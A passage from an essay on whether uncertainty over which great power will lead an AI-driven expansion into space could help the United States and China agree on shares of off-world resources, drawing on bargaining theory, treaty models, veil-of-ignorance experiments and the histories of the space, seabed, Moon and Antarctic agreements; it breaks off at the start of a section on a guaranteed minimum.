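Brennan and Buchanan expected people to agree most easily on general, long-lasting rules, since nobody can predict whom such rules will favour. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989). He described "institutional bargaining", in which many governments must all consent to a set of rules and none can foresee how the rules will affect it over the years. He argued that negotiators in that position put more effort into finding arrangements everyone can accept and less into fighting over a fixed set of gains. He also thought talks were more likely to succeed if the result looked fair to all sides and if somebody could propose a simple, obvious solution.

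Young drew his examples from natural resources and the environment, so they resemble a dispute about asteroids more than most diplomacy does. But he used them only as preliminary illustrations of his hypotheses.

James Fearon (1998) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. He argued that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the more each gains by holding out for better terms. A government might accept a slightly smaller share in a two-year agreement but hold out for a long time if the shares were permanent.

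In his model, two states can choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one, so they wait until one of them gives in. State 1 receives x a year under its preferred deal and y under the other, while state 2 receives 1 − x or 1 − y. Each year without a deal costs them c₁ and c₂, and both discount the future at a rate of r. If neither gives in at once, the average wait is:

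Expected delay = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Fearon gives an example in which each state gains one unit a year more from its preferred deal than from the other deal, loses five units for each year without a deal, and discounts the future by 10% a year. The average wait is then one year, and the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. If they discounted the future by only 1% a year, the average wait would be ten years, and they would settle in the first year less than 10% of the time. These figures describe the least efficient outcome of the model. In other outcomes, one state has some chance of giving in immediately.

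Some rough evidence fits this theory. Governments quickly agree to support a currency together, because the agreement will matter only briefly. Russia and Japan, by contrast, have argued for decades over who owns the Kuril Islands. Fearon also reinterprets the early arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Like the favourite in Moorhouse's model, he wanted to wait because he expected his side to be stronger later. Fearon admits that he could make only broad comparisons, because it is hard to measure how much a government discounts the future.

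By Brennan and Buchanan's reasoning, permanent shares of the solar system should be unusually easy to agree on, while by Fearon's they should be unusually hard. Much depends on whether the agreement assigns shares to named countries. If it gives 60% to the United States and 40% to China, each government knows which share it wants to raise. Not knowing who will lead gives both a reason to want some deal, but it gives neither a reason to accept the smaller share. If the agreement instead gives 60% to whichever power leads, neither knows which share it will receive.

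A calculation with Moorhouse's log utility shows how far this second kind of rule helps. Suppose the two powers have to decide what fraction of the resources, a, the leader will keep. A power with a chance p of leading wants to maximise p × log(a) + (1 − p) × log(1 − a). The maximum is at a = p, so each power wants the leader's share to equal its own chance of leading. At even odds, both want an equal split. At 55 to 45, one wants the leader to keep 55% and the other 45%, so a compromise should be easy. At 80 to 20, one wants the leader to keep 80% and the other 20%, and they disagree almost as much as they would over named shares.

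Fearon's result also depends on having only two possible deals. Real negotiators can usually agree on something in between, and he reports that theorists can't say in general whether this would remove the delay. When more than two states negotiate, the others may go ahead without one that holds out, which discourages holding out. A credible deadline can also help. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. An AI race has no such date, although a real chance each year that someone will win would make waiting riskier.

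Quick agreement might not be a good sign, however. In Fearon's model, states that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain hard, and he suggests they may sign something vague for other political purposes. If the United States and China settled permanent shares of the solar system in a month, the most likely explanation might be that neither expected to honour them.

### What models of environmental treaties show

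Economists have studied the timing of agreements most closely in models of environmental treaties. When one country cuts pollution, others benefit, so each has a reason to stay outside a treaty and let the members make the cuts. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, advised countries to negotiate early, because countries are more alike before they learn how much each will gain, and similar countries form coalitions more easily.

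*The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) uses a similar model. In its three-country case, each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The payoffs below follow from these assumptions.

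Without a treaty, each country cuts pollution until cutting another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country alone. The three countries cut 1, 2 and 3 units, or 6 in total. Treaty members also count one another's benefits, so if all three join, each cuts 6 units and the total is 18.

Suppose no country knows which benefit it will have, so each expects the average, 2. If all three join, each expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 6²/2 = 18. If one leaves, it will cut 2 units while the other two cut 4 each, so it expects 2 × 10 − 2²/2 = 18. A country therefore gains nothing by leaving, and the model assumes that in this case it stays.

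Now suppose the countries know their benefits. The country with a benefit of 1 would get nothing from the full treaty, because its costs would equal its benefits. If it left and the other two carried on, it would get 10.5. The remaining pair would then break up, since the country with a benefit of 2 gets 9.5 inside the pair and 10 outside. The other possible pairs fail in the same way, so there is no treaty.

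| | Benefit of 1 | Benefit of 2 | Benefit of 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, positions known | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |
| Treaty signed in ignorance, expected payoff | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| The same treaty once positions are known | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Treaty with side payments, positions known | 11.5 | 19 | 23.5 | 54 |

Ignorance nearly doubles the total payoff in this model, from 29 to 54. Risk aversion plays no part, since the countries care only about their average payoff. They agree because they see no differences among themselves when they don't know their future positions, whereas Moorhouse's powers agree because they are risk-averse. This gives the argument about space a second possible mechanism, which could work even for governments that value resources linearly.

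But an uninformed country gains exactly as much by leaving the treaty as by staying, so even a small membership fee would drive it out. Worse, when the country with a benefit of 1 learns its position, it finds that it gets nothing from the treaty and would have had 5.5 if nobody had signed (third row of the table). The treaty survives only if that country cannot leave or never learns its position. A power that fell behind or pulled ahead after signing a share agreement would certainly know its position.

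The advantage of ignorance disappears in this example if countries can pay one another. The last row shows one possible bargain, in which the country with the most to gain pays the others 12.5 units. The three countries need at least 10.5, 18 and 22.5 units to stay in the treaty, a total of 51 of the 54 available. The informed treaty therefore has 3 units to spare, while the uninformed one has none. The economist Toshiyuki Fujita extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and also found that, with side payments, it makes little difference whether countries negotiate before or after they learn their positions. Finus and Pintassilgo find that with ten or more countries, informed countries do better. Countries that differ greatly have more to gain by sharing out the work efficiently, and side payments let them divide that gain.

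Ignorance helps in these models mainly when countries know the total benefit but not their shares of it. Finus and Pintassilgo find that when countries are all in the same position and are unsure only how large the benefit is, they do better with more information because they can choose the right amount of effort. Charles Kolstad's *Systematic Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (2007) reaches the opposite result by assuming that each country either cuts pollution or doesn't, with nothing in between. Informed countries then form larger coalitions on average but end up with lower total payoffs, because the large coalitions form when each member's contribution is worth least.

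In *International environmental agreements under uncertainty* (2012), Finus and Pintassilgo looked at countries that were unsure how much cutting pollution would cost each of them. Without side payments, these countries did best if they joined the treaty before learning these costs and chose their cuts afterward. A similar sequence might suit space, with governments fixing the shares early and leaving decisions about mining and settlement until they know more.

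In the 2013 journal version of their first paper, Finus and Pintassilgo conclude that the conditions under which ignorance helps are "rather the exception than the rule". The United States and China could pay each other for concessions, so by this reasoning they depend on the veil less than the countries in Na and Shin's model do.

The treaty models also fit a contest over asteroids poorly. They produce small coalitions because a country outside a climate treaty still enjoys the cleaner air, whereas a country outside a deal to divide asteroids gets nothing and may lose its chance to mine them. Finus and Pintassilgo note that when a growing coalition harms outsiders, countries have a strong incentive to join and usually all do. Free-riding would matter more for the parts of a share agreement that benefit everyone, such as slowing a dangerous race or limiting debris.

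Uncertainty about who gains can prevent agreement. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed this for economic reforms in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). In an example of the kind they studied, 60 of 100 voters would gain 2 each from a reform and the other 40 would lose 2 each. Forty voters know that they will gain. The remaining 60 know that only 20 of them will, but not which 20. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose about 0.7, and they vote the reform down, although most voters would have gained from it.

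Unlike the countries in Na and Shin's model, the voters in this example are not equally ignorant. Something similar could happen with a treaty on space resources. If a few states were sure to benefit and a hundred others each had only a small chance of benefiting, the hundred might reject a treaty that would make the world richer. A promise to compensate the losers would solve the problem if those hundred states believed it.

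### Experiments with imagined ignorance

Psychologists have tested what happens when people merely imagine that they don't know their position. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Some participants first considered what they would want if they could be any of the people affected by a decision. They then judged the same decision without imagining this uncertainty.

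These participants more often chose the option that did the most good overall, whether in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a question about policy on self-driving cars, or a real choice between donating to a more effective charity and a less effective one. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the exercise worked only by making people think about probabilities or take someone else's point of view, and concluded that neither explained the effect.

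The donation involved real money, but the participants were not dividing it among themselves. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues came closer to testing a conflict of interest in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, a later paper from the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked 414 people in one study and 1,276 in another whether doctors should give scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Older participants ordinarily opposed the policy, but supported it when they considered what they would want if they did not know their age.

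So imagined ignorance can change people's judgement about a rule that would put them at a disadvantage. But the older participants gave up nothing by their answers. They also answered as private individuals, whereas a government would probably replace a diplomat who said she now favoured equal shares because she had imagined being Chinese. This evidence is relevant to which division officials might recognise as fair, but it is a weak guide to what they would sign.

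### Experiments with real ignorance

Experimenters can also create actual uncertainty by assigning people's positions only after they have chosen a rule. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer did this with groups of five students, as they describe in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Each group had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. A random draw then placed each member in an income class, which determined their earnings.

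More than three-quarters of the groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Almost none chose Rawls's rule of maximizing the lowest income. By analogy, states that did not know who would lead might prefer a guaranteed minimum, plus extra rewards for whoever developed the resources, over equal shares. But all of these groups chose without knowing their future positions, so the results do not show how much this ignorance helped them agree.

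*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, reports five studies with 2,508 participants, whose pay depended on their choices. Participants chose how an AI assistant should help the members of a group in which some had better positions than others. Those who did not yet know their own position were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off member than a comparison group who knew theirs. They also mentioned fairness more often, and their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain their choices.

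Weidinger and colleagues then told participants their positions and let them choose again. Those who had first chosen in ignorance were more likely to keep their original choice, even when they had a selfish reason to change it. This is some of the only experimental evidence on whether people honour a principle after they learn who has won. Weidinger and colleagues describe the result as initial support, and the amounts at stake were small. Even if people will give up a little money to remain consistent, that is weak evidence that a government would give up half the solar system.

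Insurance and fairness are hard to separate as motives because both lead people to prefer more equal rules. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch tried to separate them in *Is the Veil of Ignorance Only a Concept about Risk?* (2010) by comparing people who chose a division behind the veil with people who faced the same gamble but whose choice affected only their own income. Both men and women responded to the risk, but only the women also showed more concern for equality. For some people, then, choosing behind the veil is little more than an insurance problem, as it is in Moorhouse's model.

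None of these experiments involved two opponents bargaining with each other. The best evidence on that comes from *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues. Pairs of students tried to settle a lawsuit brought by an injured motorcyclist, and both lost money if they failed. When the students learned which side they would represent before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards.

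Every student knew their side when the bargaining began. Not knowing it earlier helped because it kept students from interpreting the evidence in their own favour as they read it. American and Chinese officials, by contrast, have always read reports on AI and rockets knowing which country they work for, and uncertainty about the future will not undo this. A joint technical assessment would come closer to the experiment's conditions if the scientists did not know which country's programme they were judging.

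Other kinds of uncertainty can make cooperation harder. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked groups of ten to contribute enough money to prevent a loss for everyone. Most groups succeeded when they knew how much they needed, but nearly all failed when they knew only that the amount lay within a wide range. Governments that want to prevent an uncontrolled race might have the same difficulty if nobody knows how much restraint is enough.

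Most of these experiments also differ from a race between great powers because chance assigned the positions and participants could do nothing to improve their odds. The United States and China can both raise their chances of leading by spending more on AI and rockets. A government that expects its own efforts to decide the result may see the prize as earned, and so be less willing to accept a rule that treats winning as luck. The experimenters also made every payment the chosen rule required, so no winner could break the rule and keep everything.

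### How parties choose electoral rules

Political parties designing an electoral system face a more realistic version of the problem. The stakes are high, the parties are rivals, and a new democracy may have no earlier elections to help them predict the result. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski reasoned as Buchanan did. He expected parties that knew their relative strength to write rules favouring the strongest, and parties that did not know it to include strong protections for losers.

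Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman found a less reassuring pattern in *Strategic Fools* (2005), a study of how parties chose electoral rules under extreme uncertainty. The parties still tried to win as many seats as they could, but they often could not tell which rule would achieve this. They therefore relied on what they knew at the time, and their choices could turn out badly for them.

Poland in 1989 shows how badly such a choice can turn out. The ruling Communists negotiated a partly free election with the Solidarity opposition. They reserved 65% of lower-house seats for themselves and their allies, and agreed to fill the rest, along with a new 100-seat Senate, by majority vote in each contest. A majority rule favors the most popular side, and Solidarity won every contested seat in the lower house and 99 in the Senate. Marek Kaminski argued in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved* (1999)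 that the Communists had overestimated their support and would have been much better off with a more proportional rule.

The Communists should have wanted insurance, but they did not know how poor their prospects were and accepted a rule that suited a likely winner. The evidence from elections may apply to great powers better than the experiments do, because it concerns organised rivals with a great deal to lose. It is still an imperfect guide, because parties can change an electoral law after a few years, while a permanent division of space would give the loser no second chance, and because courts and officials in a working democracy make the winner follow the rules.

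If governments behave like these parties, they will guess what they don't know from whatever figures they have. In late 2026 those figures are launch totals and rankings of AI models, most of which put the United States ahead. American negotiators might therefore insist on terms that benefit the leader, even if the country's true chance of leading were close to even.

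## What uncertainty did in the talks on the Moon, the seabed and Antarctica

Between 1959 and 1991, governments made agreements on Antarctica, the Moon and the deep seabed, when hardly anyone could use these places and no one had mined them commercially. These agreements support the veil argument if the parties did not know who would gain, if that uncertainty affected what they signed, and if they kept to the terms after learning more.

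### The Outer Space Treaty

RAND commentators cite the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as a success for the veil of ignorance. Diplomats, they say, banned territorial claims and nuclear weapons in orbit without knowing how anyone would occupy or arm space. If a company had already found platinum on the Moon, they argue, the discovery would have biased the same diplomats.

The US government was unsure who would lead in space. *U.S. Policy on Outer Space*, a National Security Council draft from December 1959, reported that most of the world thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space technology. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, hit the Moon and photographed its far side. The United States had launched more satellites, but they were much lighter. According to a NASA documentary history, the Soviet Union began a crash programme in 1964 to land people on the Moon. In February 1966 its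 Luna 9 probe made the first soft landing there, four months before an American craft did.

In September 1960, President Eisenhower argued for reaching an agreement on space quickly. He said in his *Address Before the 15th General Assembly of the United Nations* (1960) that nobody had yet built up vested interests there and that "barriers to agreement are now lower than they will ever be again". He compared space with atomic energy, which the United States had offered to put under international control in 1946. The Soviet Union had refused, and the chance had passed. His reasoning is close to the modern argument about timing, but he was worried about interests that would form later and did not mention a race that his own side might lose.

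Some US government lawyers wanted to wait before making space law. Buono's *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), a history of American space diplomacy, describes how the Navy's chief lawyer, Chester Ward, compared early space law to writing a highway code without knowing how cars perform. Loftus Becker, the State Department's counsel, saw no need to hurry because practice was already producing a rule that suited the United States. He pointed out that no government had objected when Sputnik flew over its territory.

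The UN General Assembly nevertheless declared in 1961 that states could not appropriate celestial bodies, and repeated this unanimously in 1963. The Outer Space Treaty therefore gave legal force to a principle that both superpowers had already endorsed.

By 1966 American officials wanted a space treaty quickly. President Johnson (1966), in *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty*, called for a ban on claims of sovereignty and added, "We should not lose time." A month later his ambassador to the UN, Goldberg (1966), wrote in *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies*, the American draft, that progress in space was so fast that governments could "allow no delay". Buono found that State Department lawyers feared a crewed landing might come before a binding ban. A departmental paper warned that territorial claims would carry existing conflicts into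 space and restrict other countries' access.

So officials did want to settle the rule before anyone landed. It is harder to show that they gave up American claims because the Soviet Union might land first. Johnson's statement doesn't mention that possibility, and a country certain of landing first could also have wanted to prevent conflict over the Moon.

The Space Review's *LBJ's Space Race* argues that Johnson offered a deal under which neither country would own the Moon, whoever got there first, because he needed money for the Vietnam War and thought that cutting the space budget might let the Soviet Union win the race. Its main evidence is a secret 1966 State Department paper, *Space Goals After the Lunar Landing*, which opens with the remark that the Moon race was still undecided. But the quoted passages are about saving money by slowing the race after the first landing, and none of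 them presents the ban on claims as insurance against defeat. The article's account of Soviet motives is weaker still, since it relies on what Khrushchev understood in 1966, two years after he lost power.

A simpler explanation is that neither side was giving up anything it wanted. Time magazine attributed the friendliness of the talks partly to the Moon being an expensive and impractical place for a military base. The *Chicago Tribune* joked that no wars of liberation were brewing on Jupiter. The Soviet military kept working on a weapon it did want, and two days before Moscow signed the treaty, it successfully tested a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead part of the way round the Earth in orbit. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided that this did not break the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because the missile would not complete a full circle.

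The disputes during the talks offer a rough test. Both sides' June 1966 drafts banned claims, and Goldberg later recalled that the two delegations were in 80% agreement when the talks opened in July. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, diplomats were still working on the rescue of astronauts, the definition of outer space and several other legal problems at the end of November, but the ban on claims was not among them.

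The two powers fought hardest over tracking stations on Earth. The United States already had agreements to track its spacecraft from Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia. The Soviet Union demanded that any country hosting a station for one power also admit the other. Each side knew which rule would help it, and the talks stalled for weeks. The Soviet Union dropped this demand only after the United States agreed that inspectors' visits to lunar bases would be reciprocal and require advance notice.

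Countries agreed quickly where they didn't know their positions and quarrelled at length where they did, as Buchanan would have predicted. But the difference in stakes would have produced the same pattern, because tracking stations were useful in 1966 and lunar territory was not.

The United States won the race to the Moon in July 1969 and kept its promise not to claim territory there. Congress insisted that the astronauts plant only the American flag, but NASA declared that this was not a territorial claim. The ban on claims outlasted the uncertainty about who would win, but the United States had little reason to break it. A research director at the US Bureau of Mines said that even pure platinum would cost too much to bring back from the Moon. American officials also made sure to keep the right to extract minerals, which they thought American companies might want one day.

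### The deep seabed

The talks on the seabed were about money from the start. Much of the deep Pacific floor is strewn with potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In a speech to the UN in November 1967, Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, predicted that an international agency in charge of the seabed could be earning $6 billion a year by 1975.

In December 1970 the General Assembly voted 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, to declare the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind". The United States voted in favour. The declaration barred states from appropriating this seabed and called for equitable sharing of the benefits, with particular attention to developing countries, but set no percentages. Sri Lanka's negotiator, Christopher Pinto, took common ownership literally and told richer countries, in a speech that Buono quotes, that anyone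 who removed nodules from the bottom of the sea was removing Pinto's property.

By then everyone could see which countries might mine the seabed, because only a few industrial countries had the ships and engineers. Nobody could yet name the firm that would succeed, but the likely candidates soon became clearer. In 1974 an American company, Deepsea Ventures, unsuccessfully asked the State Department to protect its exclusive claim to a stretch of the Pacific floor. By the end of the decade, a few consortia of American, Canadian, Japanese and western European companies had been testing equipment at sea. Zaire, Zambia, Chile and Canada mined the same metals on land, so they knew they were likely to lose out and pressed for limits on seabed production. Most delegations therefore had a rough idea of whether mining would help or hurt their countries when they bargained over Part XI, the mining chapter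 of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea.

The negotiators at the seabed talks did not know how much the nodules were worth. Early in the talks on fees, India proposed that companies pay $60 million per site before they began mining, while the United States wanted no such fee. Roger Fisher and William Ury describe in *Getting to Yes* (1981) how a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led both sides to reconsider. The model estimated a mine's costs and revenues year by year. The Indian delegate learned that his fee, due about five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible. The Americans, who had relied mostly on figures from mining companies, learned that a mine could afford to pay something in advance.

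Sebenius argued in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* that the parties could agree because they differed in their expectations about profits and their attitudes to risk. In an invented example, a mine will make either $100 million or $400 million a year. The company puts the chance of the higher figure at 10%, while developing countries put it at 50%. They compare two ways of taxing the mine.

| Tax on profits | Payment the company expects | Payment developing countries expect |
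|---|---|---|
| 40% whatever the profit | $52 million | $100 million |
| 30% of a low profit, 60% of a high one | $51 million | $135 million |

Both prefer the sliding rate because the company doubts it will ever pay the higher one. The convention included such a scale. A company could choose to pay a small charge on its output plus a share of its net proceeds. The share started at 35% and reached 70% on the most profitable slice in later years.

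This was a success for bargaining under uncertainty, but it depended on a different kind of uncertainty from the veil argument's. The companies and the developing countries knew who would pay and who would receive, but not how much, and both sides gained because they disagreed about the amount.

One clause of the convention did create a veil of ignorance for mining companies. A company applying for a site had to identify an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority, which the convention set up to run mining, then chose one part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company. The applicant divided the area fairly because it didn't know which part it would get. Governments kept this procedure when they rewrote much of the regime, and it works even when everyone knows who the miner is. But it did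 not guarantee that poorer countries would do the mining. A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, later obtained reserved sites through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga.

The larger bargain collapsed before anyone had mined the seabed commercially. Part XI limited production, gave the Authority's company a privileged position and required private miners to sell that company their technology. American negotiators under President Carter had accepted the financial terms and expected to finish the treaty soon. The Reagan administration reopened the question in 1981, voted against the convention the next year and refused to sign it. The likely American miners were the same under both presidents, so their identity alone cannot explain the refusal. Reagan's officials objected to any international body that could direct private companies and redistribute their income.

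In 1994 other governments revised Part XI to win over the United States and its allies. They dropped compulsory sales of technology, the production limits and the detailed scale of payments. The United States signed the revision, but the Senate has never approved it. Twenty-five years later the Authority was still working out what miners should pay, with help from another economic model built at the same university (Kirchain, Roth and colleagues, 2019, *Development of an Economic Model and System of Payments*). In 2021 commercial mining seemed about to start "after faltering for many years" (Krutilla, Good and colleagues, 2021, *Addressing Fundamental Uncertainty in Benefit–Cost Analysis*). In March 2026 the Authority's members were still negotiating the rules for mining (Berman, Owley and Broad, 2026).

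Meanwhile the United States kept its own legal route to seabed mining. In 1980 Congress had passed a law to give American miners interim protection. *Don't Resurrect the Law of the Sea Treaty*, a polemic against the convention, recalls this law with approval. Congress also taxed seabed minerals at about 0.75% of their value to pay for any sharing that a future treaty might require, but the tax lapsed after ten years without raising anything for that purpose. American governments have maintained since the original talks that countries outside the convention may mine. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* defends that position.

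In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law, and The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. In January 2026 the government merged the two stages of the application into one. In his order, Trump also asked for a report on whether an international system for sharing benefits was feasible, but he did not make licences wait for one.

The seabed is therefore a better example of what happens without a veil than of agreement behind one. RAND's commentators recommend the Authority as a model for space mining, but more than 30 years after it was established in 1994, it has not yet distributed any revenue from commercial mining. The United States, home to some of the companies most likely to mine the seabed, has not joined.

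### The Moon Agreement

Nobody was mining the Moon in 1979, and nobody had visited it for seven years. If ignorance made sharing easy, the Moon Agreement should have succeeded where the seabed talks were struggling. The *New York Times* wrote that setting rules would be "far easier now" than once powerful nations could see how to exploit the Moon for profit.

The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote. In the United States, opposition came from aerospace companies and the L-5 Society, a group of space settlement enthusiasts. The society's lawyer, Leigh Ratiner, told senators in 1980 that sharing with all mankind meant restricting "certain parts of mankind", above all the United States. Alexander Haig, then president of United Technologies, wrote to the State Department that developing countries wanted control of raw materials and a right to the technology for extracting them. By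 December a third of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had promised in writing to oppose the agreement. Reagan's election ended any chance of ratification.

These opponents had no lunar mines to protect, but they knew which side of the bargain they would be on. American companies might pay, and countries such as Sri Lanka, which one critic named, would receive a share. The bargain offered companies such as Boeing no real insurance, because Sri Lanka was very unlikely to mine the Moon first and share its profits with them. The poorer states had little else to offer in exchange.

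There was more uncertainty about whether the United States or the Soviet Union would lead, so the agreement might have appealed to both as protection against the other. But senators Jacob Javits and Frank Church argued that it would favour Moscow. American mining would depend on private investors, whom the sharing rules would frighten away, while the Soviet state could go on exploiting the Moon and call it science. The senators could reach this conclusion without knowing who was ahead, because they knew how each country organised its economy. Even when rivals don't know who will lead, they may be able to see that a rule that applies equally to both would hurt one of them more.

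The agreement's timing was also the opposite of what Forethought's essay recommends. Article 11 required any sharing of benefits to take account of both poor countries' needs and the efforts of those who had explored the Moon, but it put off creating the actual regime until exploitation was "about to become feasible". Governments would then have bargained over shares when they could already see who would be mining.

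For an investor, this was worse than a known tax. A company that knew it would owe 20% of its profits could decide whether to go ahead, but one told that governments would set the rate after it had developed the machinery had to allow for the worst. Ratiner compared ratification to buying "a pig in a poke", and this uncertainty over the rule gave his clients a reason to refuse. The veil argument requires a clear rule and uncertainty about each party's future position, and the Moon Agreement offered almost the reverse.

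The spacefaring countries also lost no income and faced no urgent conflict by refusing to join, because no mining was under way. The Soviet Union, which had proposed its own draft in 1971, never joined either. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012 but withdrew with effect from January 2024, after signing the Artemis Accords, which leaves the agreement with 17 parties. Buono concludes that American companies had kept lunar development possible without needing to own any of the Moon.

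### Antarctica

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the 1950s, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The dispute was serious enough that Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party in 1952. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. These nine countries were among the 12 that signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. DPLA's online exhibition *Outer Space Treaty* describes how Eisenhower used the treaty as a model for space.

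The signatories left open who owned what. They agreed that no country would have to give up a claim, that none could make a new one, and that nothing done while the treaty lasted would strengthen or weaken any claim. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Antarctic Treaty* described this as keeping the legal status quo for as long as the treaty lasted.

These governments knew their own positions well. They were less sure whether other countries would ever accept their claims, and nobody knew what lay under the ice. A freeze on claims suited them whether or not they felt this uncertainty. A claimant convinced that it would eventually win could sign because it surrendered nothing, and so could a rival convinced that the claimant would lose. Overconfidence therefore does much less harm to an agreement to leave the question open than to an agreement on shares, which it can wreck.

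The Antarctic Treaty allowed any of its leading members to demand a review conference after 30 years, but none has done so since that date arrived in 1991. This success is hard to credit to the veil of ignorance, because the treaty left out minerals, the subject most likely to cause trouble.

When the members did take up minerals, they used the argument about timing. In 1981 they called for rules "as a matter of urgency", and negotiators hoped to finish before anyone found a deposit worth fighting over. They did so in June 1988, when 33 countries adopted a convention in Wellington that would have let companies apply to prospect and mine. The convention is probably the best evidence in the four cases that people can write rules for a resource without knowing where it is.

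Even so, the convention had to reflect what countries did know about their positions. Claimant states got seats on the committees that would regulate mining in the sectors they claimed, and both superpowers were guaranteed a seat on every committee. The convention avoided the hardest question, how to divide profits among countries, by assigning no shares and directing any surplus from fees mainly to Antarctic research.

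The convention could not take effect without the claimant states, and in 1989 Australia and France refused to ratify it. Nobody had discovered a rich deposit in the meantime. The *Exxon Valdez* had spilled oil along the coast of Alaska that March, and environmental groups were campaigning to turn Antarctica into a park. Paul Keating, Australia's treasurer, also objected that Australia would get no guaranteed royalties from the territory it claimed. He still regarded the minerals there as Australia's, even though it was uncertain what they were worth.

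Two years later, in 1991, the members signed a protocol in Madrid that banned mining altogether. It took effect in 1998, and until 2048 they can lift the ban only by unanimous agreement. After that, a large majority could replace it, but only with binding rules on mining. The United States insisted on a further provision that lets any country withdraw on two years' notice if a review conference after 2048 adopts a change and it has not taken effect within three years. The United States was willing to give up mining for half a century, at a time when no company was asking to mine, but not permanently.

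### Renouncing and sharing

The table separates agreements not to claim territory from agreements on mining and its proceeds.

| Agreement | Did the parties know who would gain? | Did not knowing help? | Did the terms last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not to claim** | | | |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | They knew who had claims but not what these were worth | Perhaps a little | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No, the Moon race was open | Possibly, but low stakes explain as much | Yes |
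| **On mining and its proceeds** | | | |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Broadly, yes | No | The likely miners never accepted them |
| Seabed convention, 1982 | Largely, yes | Only on the size of payments | No, governments rewrote them in 1994 |
| Antarctic minerals convention, 1988 | In part | Yes, in drafting the rules | They never took effect |

The agreements not to claim territory lasted, but none of the original agreements on mining did. A ban on claims is easier to keep because the leader doesn't have to hand anything over and may not even have to give up the resource. The American seabed law of 1980 disclaims sovereignty over the ocean floor while licensing companies to mine it, and the American space law of 2015 does much the same for asteroids. A leader could keep a promise not to claim territory and still take most of the resources beyond Earth.

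These cases don't show that sharing is impossible. The parties who discussed sharing also knew roughly who would pay, so we can't tell whether it failed because it is harder or because the veil had already lifted. The cases also aren't independent, since diplomats modelled the space treaty on the Antarctic one and borrowed the idea of common heritage for the Moon from the seabed talks. Moorhouse proposes that two rivals with similar chances of winning a great prize, the United States and China, fix their shares of it. No such pair of rivals has tried this in any of these places.

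One agreement to share has survived, and it owed little to ignorance. Under Article 82 of the seabed convention, coastal states may exploit the continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles from shore, but must pay for what they produce there. They owe nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1% of the value of production in the sixth year, rising by a point a year to 7% from the twelfth. Countries with broad shelves, such as Canada and Australia, knew they would be the ones paying. They agreed because other countries recognised their rights to the shelf in return. The percentages are small, and no large oilfield has yet seriously tested the agreement, but governments kept it when they rewrote the rules for the deep seabed in 1994.

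## What terms could be agreed when the uncertainty is only partial

The United States probably has the best chance of leading an expansion into space, perhaps 65–85%. At those odds, it and China can still insure each other against losing, but equal shares are no longer the obvious terms. A deal has to appeal to a country that knows it is ahead, and to officials who doubt that any expansion is coming or feel sure that their own country will win.

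### An unequal division

The simplest way to get the likely winner to agree is to offer it a larger share. Suppose a treaty assigned three-quarters of off-world resources to the United States and a quarter to China. In Moorhouse's model with square-root utility, the United States would insist on at least 43% if it had a 65% chance of winning, and 73% if it had an 85% chance. China's minimum would be 13% in the first case and 3% in the second. Both countries would therefore accept this split if the United States' chance of winning were anywhere from 65% to 85%, and they wouldn't have to agree on the exact odds.

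Overconfidence is harder to accommodate. An American government that put its chance of winning at 90% would demand an 81% share and reject the treaty. Naming each country's share would also require both governments to acknowledge publicly which of them is weaker. A Chinese leader might find that hard to sign even if the share itself were worth accepting, and an American president would have to explain why a country that was losing should get a quarter of the solar system.

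### A guaranteed minimum

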